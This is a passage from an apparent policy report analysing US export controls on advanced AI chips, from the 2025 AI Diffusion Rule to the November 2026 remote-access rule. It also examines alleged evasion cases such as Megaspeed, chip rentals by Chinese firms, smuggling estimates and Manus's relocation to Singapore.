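In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It expanded the existing controls into a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips and added a new control on the weights of some AI models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains. The exceptions mattered more than the requirement. They depended on both where a company was based and where it wanted to build, and they combined these two criteria more elaborately than any earlier rule had.

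The rules were most lenient for allied places, which could receive chips under a license exception. The list, reproduced on JD Supra, a website that carries law firms' articles, includes Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. For certain transactions, the recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the listed places, whether by physical shipment or by access through rented servers. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the bureau had to receive the certificate before the first export.

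Most other countries had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies could avoid the cap by earning one of two approved statuses. "Universal" status was open to companies with headquarters in the United States or an allied country. It let them build in most of the world without applying each time, but they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country elsewhere. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. "National" status was open to companies based anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. It gave each company a separate allocation in a particular country, which would reach about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

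According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's published answers to questions, if a company with no special status obtained a license, its chips counted against the host country's cap. Once the company gained national status, its chips counted against its own allocation instead. Chips for companies with universal status never counted against the country's cap. Where several firms shared a data center, the bureau told the owner of the chips to apply.

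The effect would have been very uneven. Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. If all of its chips had counted, universal status would have let Google put 350,000 in Malaysia, enough for three runs the size of the one in Johor. Malaysian companies without special status would have had to share a national cap enough for half of one such run.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued that the rule would backfire because countries under chip caps would turn to open-source AI and China would become its main backer. Supporters of the rule had replied that it affected few countries, because most AI data centers were in the United States and allied countries anyway. CSIS thought this understated the harm to countries like Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's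 third-largest data center industry.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so the 75, 7 and 50 percent limits were never tested. The only evidence on them is how strongly companies and allied governments objected. The limits remain the clearest example of a government using its authority over a company's headquarters to dictate where the company puts its computers.

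### The year the headquarters test seemed to lapse

The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test for the most advanced chips from section 744.23 to section 742.6, as part of its new worldwide license requirement. When Commerce stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could not tell whether the headquarters test still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy those chips without a license, as in 2022.

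Some exporters seem to have assumed that they could ship chips to Chinese firms outside China. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) described a year in which the administration "left the door open", and cited an industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were shipped. This is the closest these rule changes come to a test of the headquarters rule, since doubt about that rule coincided with large sales to the companies it had covered. But the estimate comes from a single unnamed person, and there is no figure for the previous year to compare it with.

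On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the headquarters test still applied everywhere outside the United States because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson said the requirements had "been in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). Crowell & Moring, another law firm, interpreted the guidance the same way in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) and told exporters to keep applying for licenses.

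Under the guidance, genuine data center operators that otherwise followed the regulations could keep using and servicing chips they had already installed "until further notice". The headquarters test could therefore block new shipments, but the chips that Chinese subsidiaries had received during the year of uncertainty stayed in use.

By then Commerce had also loosened the rule for China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for license applications to send some chips to buyers in China, but kept the presumption for Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of a license for those chips at home than at a subsidiary abroad, which is hard to explain if a headquarters test is meant to treat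 the two alike.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule added two requirements that affected chip rental. Buyers needed procedures to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network, and license applications had to list any remote users who were located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. Commerce thus got the names of some remote users for the first time, but only when someone applied for a license.

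### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Commerce released the remote-access rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies before the public comments on it. Unusually, the bureau said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before.

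According to the official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule should make it harder for companies based in D:5 countries to use American chips to train advanced models (called "Super Intelligence" models in the text, after the Trump administration's term for AI). Frontier training is therefore the stated reason for the rule, but the legal test does not include the size of a training run.

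That test is in the new section 744.24. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in a D:5 country or Macau. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and the authorities may infer it from signs that somebody deliberately avoided finding out. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers also have to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

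"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At about 15,800 TPP for each H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The threshold seems to count all of a data center's customers from these countries together, so ten Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would exceed it. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

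This threshold is tiny for frontier training. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 FLOP that the invented run completes in a month, and that run uses more than 130 times the threshold. Such a low limit also catches companies doing ordinary work, but it makes a large amount of rented capacity very hard to hide. Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad. To stay below the threshold at each site, they would have to spread that capacity over some 1,350 data centers, and Richardson and colleagues found only 775 data center projects of any kind outside the United States.

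The limit also covers a cluster split between buildings if they are "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as one unit. Three sites with 300 H100s each have about 4.7 million TPP apiece, far below the threshold, but together they have 14.2 million and exceed it if they are linked. The definition does not depend on whether companies can train well across several sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

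The rule gets around the old opinions by regulating the chips' end use. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and now wants to rent them to a company in Shanghai. It ships nothing, but the chips change from a permitted use to a restricted one, and the rule treats this as a transfer within Malaysia that needs a license. This applies even if the present owner took no part in the original sale. A license is still needed if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts does not apply. According to Wiley Rein, the bureau has narrowed its old position considerably without overturning it.

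A data center that already served such customers before the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". This penalty could work without American officials entering foreign data centers, because data center businesses need new chips every few years and almost all the good ones are American. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese customers remotely. Commerce may therefore consider some of these deployments violations even though their operators believe they were lawful.

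Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next, are exempt because Commerce does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption helps companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which rent chips abroad for this work. Unlike the earlier rules, it depends on someone being able to check what the chips are used for, because the same chips can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same day.

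### Licenses for five countries

The rule's other main provision is again based on location. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a license, whoever the final user is. Commerce says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips may end up with someone other than the declared buyer. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips in this way. Commerce can add more countries later. The idea had been around for some time. Baker Botts' *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy* mentioned reports of draft controls on Malaysia and Thailand soon after the administration gave up the AI Diffusion Rule.

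Companies based in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is based there, do not need this license as long as the transactions are reported to Commerce, which according to Stan must happen monthly. In the hypothetical training run, the Texas company's Malaysian subsidiary is exempt, but a Malaysian or French company buying identical chips has to apply.

Commerce has given itself leverage over the host countries as well. A government that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. Commerce could also put individual foreign companies on the Entity List, its blacklist of firms that Americans may not supply without a license.

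### Responses in Southeast Asia and from industry

Malaysia has the most to lose. Its data centers have attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Lenders pulled back before the rule was issued. On November 13, with a smuggling investigation under way and new controls expected, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stopped (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). After the rule came out, *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026) identified the projects at risk as those that depend on demand from Chinese AI companies.

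The Malaysian government partly conceded. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that data center operators should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that by December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere.

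Anwar's distinction follows the nationality principle, but it doesn't match the rule, which exempts American buyers from the five-country license and burdens other buyers. Malaysia also can't do much to enforce the distinction, because a Malaysian or Chinese-owned data center that ignores the rule with its own government's approval still has to get its next chips from a supplier that obeys the Commerce Department.

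Malaysia has also been developing its own location-based rules. In July 2025 it began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to *The US-China AI Chip War*, an analysis from the Singapore-based commentary site Fulcrum. The permit does not cover how the chips are used inside Malaysia. On November 12, 2026, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* reported that the government was considering a law to monitor how data centers operate and use such chips. If passed, the law could let Malaysian inspectors monitor data centers in ways American inspectors cannot, so US pressure may give Malaysia better oversight tools than the United States has. However, a government that depends on the industry may be reluctant to inspect it closely.

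Two Singaporean ministries said they were consulting affected companies and did "not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Fulcrum considers Singapore well placed because it already has strong export controls. Thailand is more exposed because data center investment there has grown quickly as part of a national AI plan, and press reports have linked a Bangkok firm involved in that plan to alleged diversion.

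Much of the industry's first reaction came through its lawyers. The law firm Morrison Foerster singles out the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Those two details determine how many ordinary cloud businesses the rule covers.

### The case for and against controlling rented chips

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the rule's aim as aligning remote access with the controls on physical shipments. If the United States refuses to sell a company 100,000 chips because of what the company might train on them, letting it rent 100,000 for the same purpose defeats the refusal. The argument is hard to dispute if one accepts the refusal to sell.

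The best objection to pushing Chinese developers off foreign clouds is that a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one. A cloud operator can close an account in minutes, but nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. The operator also holds contracts, payment records and usage data that a government could ask for. Pushing these developers out gives up that control and information, and encourages them to use domestic or smuggled chips that no foreign regulator will see.

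How much this matters depends on whether anyone was using the control. There is little sign that anyone was before 2026, since American cloud companies had no general duty to report their Chinese customers. A compromise would have allowed renting if operators identified the customer and reported large training runs. The new rule allows this, since Commerce can attach conditions to a license, but the rule is only a few weeks old, and it is too early to know whether Commerce will grant many licenses.

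One commercial objection is that American cloud companies will lose customers to foreign ones. The rule partly addresses this by applying to any operator that uses covered chips, wherever it is based, but this works only while there are no good alternatives to American chips. CSIS's warning about driving countries toward China also applies, though CSIS was writing about caps on most of the world, and the present list has five countries.

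The biggest open question is how well Chinese developers can replace the computing power they rent. Zakaria estimates that they rent a little over a third of the computing power available to them. Without it, they would still have the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s, or 18 times what the Johor run needs, although much of that is scattered or in use for other work. The rule could slow Chinese frontier training considerably, but on these numbers it would not end it.

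### What a combination of anchors can reach

The destination and headquarters tests each left an obvious loophole. Under the destination test, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. After the headquarters test closed that route, the company could still rent chips from someone else. The table shows how the three enforced versions of the rules would treat 100,000 H100s held by different parties. It omits the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced.

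| Owner and site of the chips | User | October 2022 | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, in China | Itself | License | License | License |
| Chinese company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | Its parent | No license | License | License |
| Texas company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | Shanghai developer | No license | No license | License |
| French company, in France | Shanghai developer | No license | No license | License |
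| French company, in Malaysia | Itself | No license | No license | License |
| Texas company's subsidiary, in Malaysia | San Francisco developer | No license | No license | No license, but regular reports |

Under the 2026 rule, either headquarters or location can trigger the license requirement. A Chinese customer triggers it in any country, and a site in Malaysia triggers it for almost any buyer. A company that moves its chips from Johor to France avoids the location test, but still needs a license if its customer is Chinese. Hiding that customer behind a shell company may avoid the customer test, but in Johor the company still has to explain itself in a license application. An American headquarters instead exempts a company, presumably because Commerce trusts American companies more and can punish them more easily.

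The combined rule still depends on the chip being American. Otherwise, the United States would have no straightforward basis for regulating a French company that rents computers in France to a Chinese one. Few other governments could copy the rule, because few have a product that every data center needs. Malaysia could require a license for every AI chip on its territory, but it has nothing to withhold from a data center in France. For most countries, the US rules are therefore better evidence of how companies get around rules based on headquarters or location than of what a combined rule would achieve.

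The chip export rules also offer little guidance on supervising a training run, because they control who may have computing power and place almost no limits on how it is used. Two measures came closer. The AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce formally rescinded in November 2026, tied a legal duty to the size of a run by controlling the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Commerce's January 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers would also have required American cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreigners. Through these measures the government would have learned that a run existed, but no one would have had to test the model or take precautions while training it.

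The developer in San Francisco can therefore comply with all these rules and still train its model in Johor however it likes. Commerce would receive reports that cover the chips sent there but not the model. If the developer's staff thought the model was becoming dangerous during training, the export regulations would not require them to tell anyone.

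## Cases of subsidiaries, relocated companies and rented capacity

Each version of the US chip rules relied on a fact that a company could try to change or hide, such as where it was incorporated, who owned it or where its chips were. Several companies have tested these rules in practice, but the evidence about their conduct is uneven and consists mostly of accusations. Below, indictments, blacklistings and news reports count as allegations, and only verdicts and guilty pleas count as findings.

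### Megaspeed and the place of incorporation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). In a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate, US Senator Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese company he described as government-owned. Swiftdata, another Singapore company, has been Megaspeed's sole owner since late 2023.

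On paper, then, both the company and its parent are Singaporean. An exporter checking the Singapore register would have found no sign that the 2023 headquarters test might apply to Megaspeed. Other evidence raises doubts, though it doesn't prove Chinese ownership. Liang (2026) reported that an interior design firm occupied the registered address of the parent, Swiftdata. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, found a "web of ultimate beneficial owners" that may have ties to China. Cotton, relying on a *New York Times* investigation, alleged in his letter that most of the executives were based in China. If they also ran the company from there, it would be Chinese under the real seat test, despite its Singapore registration.

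The company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, counted seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. One of them, Speedmatrix in Malaysia, placed some of the largest hardware orders.

The diversion allegation is based on a gap between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 were mostly of the newer Blackwell generation, so Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents,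 slightly more than the hypothetical training run in Johor uses. Some may have been in storage or in transit. Cotton's letter mentions chips that US officials found still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Epoch AI allows that none of the missing chips may have gone to China.

### Two governments investigate one company

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring of chip shipments found suspicious activity. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department later published an unusual joint statement about the case, and The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the timeline. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents, together with Singaporean police, inspected the company in person and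 interviewed its chief executive. This cooperation is consistent with the rule against exercising power in another state's territory. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore has said that it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", so its police looked for breaches of Singaporean law, in particular false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence of an offense by the former chief executive, but issued a warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information. Their investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed this on November 24, 2026. Singapore had full authority over the company because it was incorporated there, but had no law of its own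 against what most worried the US government.

The day before Wong spoke, Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List along with six other companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba. Commerce now refuses licenses to supply them by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule at length, notes that Commerce's stated reason is a "significant risk" of diversion. Commerce did not claim that any diversion had happened, and no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported.

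Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable American and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues.

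Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the US government blacklisted the company. But in July 2025, Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for Nvidia equipment with a server maker in California.

### Inspur, Aivres and the limits of a list of names

That supplier, Aivres Systems, has ownership links to Inspur, a large Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since March 2023. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters report based on internal Megaspeed records, which cover 110 deals and other transactions from 2024 and 2025. Speedmatrix's largest orders with Aivres were for some 3,450 servers with H100 chips, 3,066 with H200s and 249 large Blackwell units. With components, they total about $2.5 billion. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres filled or whether it obtained any licenses it needed.

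A company related to a blacklisted one could do this business because the Entity List works by name. Commerce has traditionally applied a "legally distinct" test to such companies. Inspur's listing covers a branch in China, even one that uses another name, because the branch is legally part of Inspur. It does not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary until Commerce adds that subsidiary's name. Founding another company takes far less effort than an interagency committee needs to list it, which favors companies trying to evade the list.

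Aivres also benefits from being in California. The Entity List restricts exports, reexports and transfers abroad, and Nvidia's sales to Aivres are domestic. When Aivres ships the finished servers to Malaysia, it is an American exporter, and the license requirement depends mainly on the destination and the buyer. Malaysia was not on the list of controlled destinations in 2024 or 2025, and Speedmatrix had a parent company in Singapore.

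The Aivres case suggests that a location rule does not by itself solve the problem of enforcement. US officials could search the company's California premises with a warrant, which is far more than they could do in Johor. But they had no rule that treated a Chinese-linked company in California differently from any other exporter.

### The 50 percent rule, in force for six weeks

The Commerce Department tried to end the practice of adding subsidiaries to the Entity List one at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, took effect in late September 2025 and extended the list's restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. The Treasury Department has long used the same threshold for financial sanctions.

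In the rule's worked example, Companies A and B are both on the list. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent. The rule adds their stakes together, and the total of 50 percent brings C under the restrictions. Because C is restricted and owns half of Company D, D is restricted as well.

| | A's share of C | B's share of C | Total | C restricted | D restricted (C owns 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
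| Commerce's example | 35% | 15% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| A sells one percentage point | 34% | 15% | 49% | No | No |

D is fully covered even though the listed companies' economic interest in it is only 25 percent (half of a half), because the shares are not multiplied along the chain. In the second row, selling a single percentage point ends coverage of both companies. An exporter would still have to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign and investigate it, and Commerce could still list C by name.

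If a subsidiary's listed owners face different restrictions, the stricter set applies to the subsidiary. Exporters are strictly liable, so an honest mistake about who owns the customer is no defense. An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out, apply for a license or find an exception. This moves the work of tracing ownership from the government to the exporter, which may have no better access to a private company's share register.

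Under the rule, listing Swiftdata alone would have covered Megaspeed, which it owns outright, and any subsidiaries in which Megaspeed holds at least half. Apex would still have needed its own entry, because it belongs to Alibaba. The rule extends only from a listed owner to the companies it owns, so listing Apex would not have restricted Alibaba. It is also unclear whether the rule would have covered Aivres, because the text refers to "foreign" entities and Aivres is in California.

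The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal with China that Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

A country can easily bargain over ownership rules aimed at its companies. If a government relied on such a rule to supervise frontier training, its own trade negotiators could agree to drop it.

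### Customers that own no chips

Chinese developers can avoid an ownership test, however far it traces a chain of companies, by renting chips from a company they don't own. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company called Aolani. These chips have a combined TPP of about 1.3 billion and could complete the hypothetical Johor run in about 35 days. The arrangement is also more than 100 times the threshold in the remote-access rule of November 2026, so Aolani would now have a reason to seek a license.

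The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, had also gained access to Blackwell chips in Osaka, working through an intermediary with Datasection, a Japanese company. Because the chips' owner and the site were both Japanese, neither a list of Chinese subsidiaries nor a location rule aimed at high-risk countries would have identified Tencent as the user.

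These two arrangements are known mainly from news reports. Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed are better documented because of the internal records. They list Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, as a customer for computing services under an agreement that runs until March 2028. The sums include deposits, amendments and overlapping transactions, so adding them all up would be a mistake, but some individual entries are informative.

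In one entry, Apex agrees to pay $1.1 billion for an additional 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. (A petaflop here is a thousand trillion operations per second.) Speedmatrix's July 2025 order from Aivres was for 249 Blackwell units:

44,820 ÷ 249 = 180 petaflops per unit

This equals the 16-bit speed of a standard rack of 72 such chips at 2.5 petaflops each. In another pair of entries, Apex signs an agreement for 2,248 computing modules and Speedmatrix orders 2,248 H200 servers. The matching numbers suggest that Megaspeed bought hardware specifically for this one customer, although The Straits Times does not draw that conclusion. If Aivres delivered the 249 racks, they would provide as much 16-bit computing power as about 45,000 H100s, enough to complete the Johor run in nine weeks.

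The deposits support the same conclusion. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 units and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per unit. Speedmatrix's order from Aivres, including the associated components, came to about $3.8 million per unit. If the units are comparable, Apex deposited about nine-tenths of the price of hardware it would never own.

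Renting chips this way was generally lawful at the time and is separate from the allegation that chips went missing. Alibaba could have trained models in Malaysia on every one of these machines without any smuggling. To learn about the rental, a US official would have needed the contract between Apex and Megaspeed, two Singapore companies. A Malaysian inspector could have visited the machines, but would probably have found only Speedmatrix's name on them.

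China was best placed to learn about all three arrangements. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are Chinese companies, so the nationality principle allows China to regulate what they do in Johor or Osaka. A headquarters rule for frontier training would work well in these cases if the home state wanted to enforce it. The United States had a harder task because it was trying to apply a test based on Chinese headquarters from outside China.

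### A private company's ownership limit

Companies can also base their own rules on where a customer is headquartered. Anthropic has long refused to offer its Claude models in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred them from doing so in a notice called *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The terms exclude any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where Anthropic does not sell, regardless of where the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even when they operate abroad.

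Anthropic's rule is close to the government's suspended Affiliates Rule, but it depends on whether the owner is headquartered in China rather than whether the owner is on a list, so only Anthropic's rule covers ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. The ownership thresholds also differ slightly. A joint venture split evenly between a listed Chinese company and a French one would meet the government's threshold of "50 percent or more" but not Anthropic's, which is more than half.

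Enforcement is easier for Anthropic than for a government in one way, because it can close an account without another country's permission. But it has to rely on what customers disclose about their owners, and it cannot search their offices or compel a bank to explain who is paying. Its rule also covers only its own products, so a customer that loses access to Claude can still train its own model on rented chips.

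### Smuggling and the declared location

A rule based on chip location works only if someone knows where the chips are. Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents is the most careful attempt to measure how often the declared location was false. It covers only hardware that physically moved, so it excludes the rentals described above.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. The first approach adds up public allegations about chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false claims and undiscovered cases, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second is based on the market inside China, where reselling these chips is legal and sellers advertise openly enough for journalists to find them. It multiplies the number of vendors by a plausible volume for each and allows for chips that never pass through a vendor,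 which gives about 700,000, with a wider range. The two results roughly agree, which is encouraging, though both approaches draw on some of the same news reports.

The first estimate depends heavily on two cases. Allegations in the database total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 141,000 come from the case against people connected with Supermicro, an American server maker, and 111,000 from the Megaspeed case. Together the two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total, and no court has ruled on either.

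| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 missing chips | Investigation and blacklisting |
| Owner of a California technology company | More than $300 million of servers | Indictment |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

The Supermicro case became public in March 2026 with the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the servers went first to a front company. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of them in China, though other passages imply considerably more. The California case, in the Department of Justice's *San Gabriel Man Arrested on Federal Charges* (2026), dates from October, after Epoch AI's estimate. Only the Hao Global case, the smallest in the table, counts as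 a finding here.

C4ADS used shipping records, which are firmer evidence but show a much smaller flow. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. Speedmatrix's order for H100 servers came to about $245,000 per server, so the average shipment was worth roughly as much as one server. Chinese procurement records also show that universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, often as one item in a much larger contract.

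At those prices the shipments contained perhaps a few hundred chips, while Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS considers its own count far too low because it includes only chips explicitly named in the documents. Anyone diverting large numbers of chips would presumably declare them as something else on customs forms.

Chip smuggling weakens the exporting country's location rule much more than it weakens oversight in general, because once the chips are in Shenzhen, China has authority over the building, the machines and usually the developer.

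### Manus moves to Singapore

Unlike the companies above, which moved or rented chips, Manus relocated its headquarters. It sells an AI agent, a program that carries out multistep tasks such as research with little supervision, which its founders built in China. In the summer of 2025, a few months after the agent became famous, the company moved to Singapore and laid off most of its Chinese staff. In December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more and said that no Chinese ownership would remain.

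The Chinese government treated the sale of Manus as subject to Chinese law, even though the company had left China by every test based on corporate structure. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with China's laws on technology exports and overseas investment. In March the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had told two of the founders, who were in China, not to leave the country. In April China's main economic planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it.

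China based its claim on where the technology and the people had come from. The United States makes a similar claim over Nvidia chips, which still applies after the chips change owner and country. Part of China's leverage was also territorial, because the founders were within its borders. This suggests that a developer hoping to escape a strict home state gains little protection from moving its headquarters while key staff, their families or the original code remain in that state.

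The Manus case is weaker evidence about frontier training. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so neither government had a giant training run to supervise. Beijing intervened to keep valuable technology from an American buyer. The intervention showed that a former home state can obstruct a sale, but not that it can inspect a company's work in Singapore or stop a training run there.

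China has since proposed to act earlier. On October 16, 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

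Under these rules, a company in Manus's position would probably have to go to the government before moving its agent technology to Singapore, and Beijing would not have to wait for a buyer. The controls could also affect a Chinese developer that uses chips in Malaysia, if running a restricted model there counts as deploying it overseas. That would give China notice of some activity in Johor that a Malaysian location rule might not cover. But because online access is exempt, a company could keep a model on servers in China and sell access to it worldwide without triggering the controls.

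### The cases nobody has found

These cases prove that each route exists, and the Megaspeed records show in unusual detail how a rental can be arranged. They are poor evidence of how common each route is, because some routes are easier to detect than others. Comparing two inventory counts can reveal a missing chip, but a lawful rental through an intermediary leaves a private contract that prosecutors had little reason to request before November 2026.

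Epoch AI had to guess what share of chip smuggling is detected. Its central estimate is 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60. The same set of cases implies eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 percent as at 80. Chip smuggling may be easier to detect than tax evasion, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments, or harder, because the buyers are in a country that does not punish them.

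The known cases also leave out companies that obeyed the rules. If the headquarters test of 2023 persuaded a dozen Chinese companies not to buy chips through subsidiaries, those decisions would have led to no indictments or news stories. Counting only evasions makes any rule look worse than it is, especially one that is heavily investigated. American export rules have attracted far more prosecutors and journalists than any other country's, which helps explain why nearly all the known evasions are of American rules.

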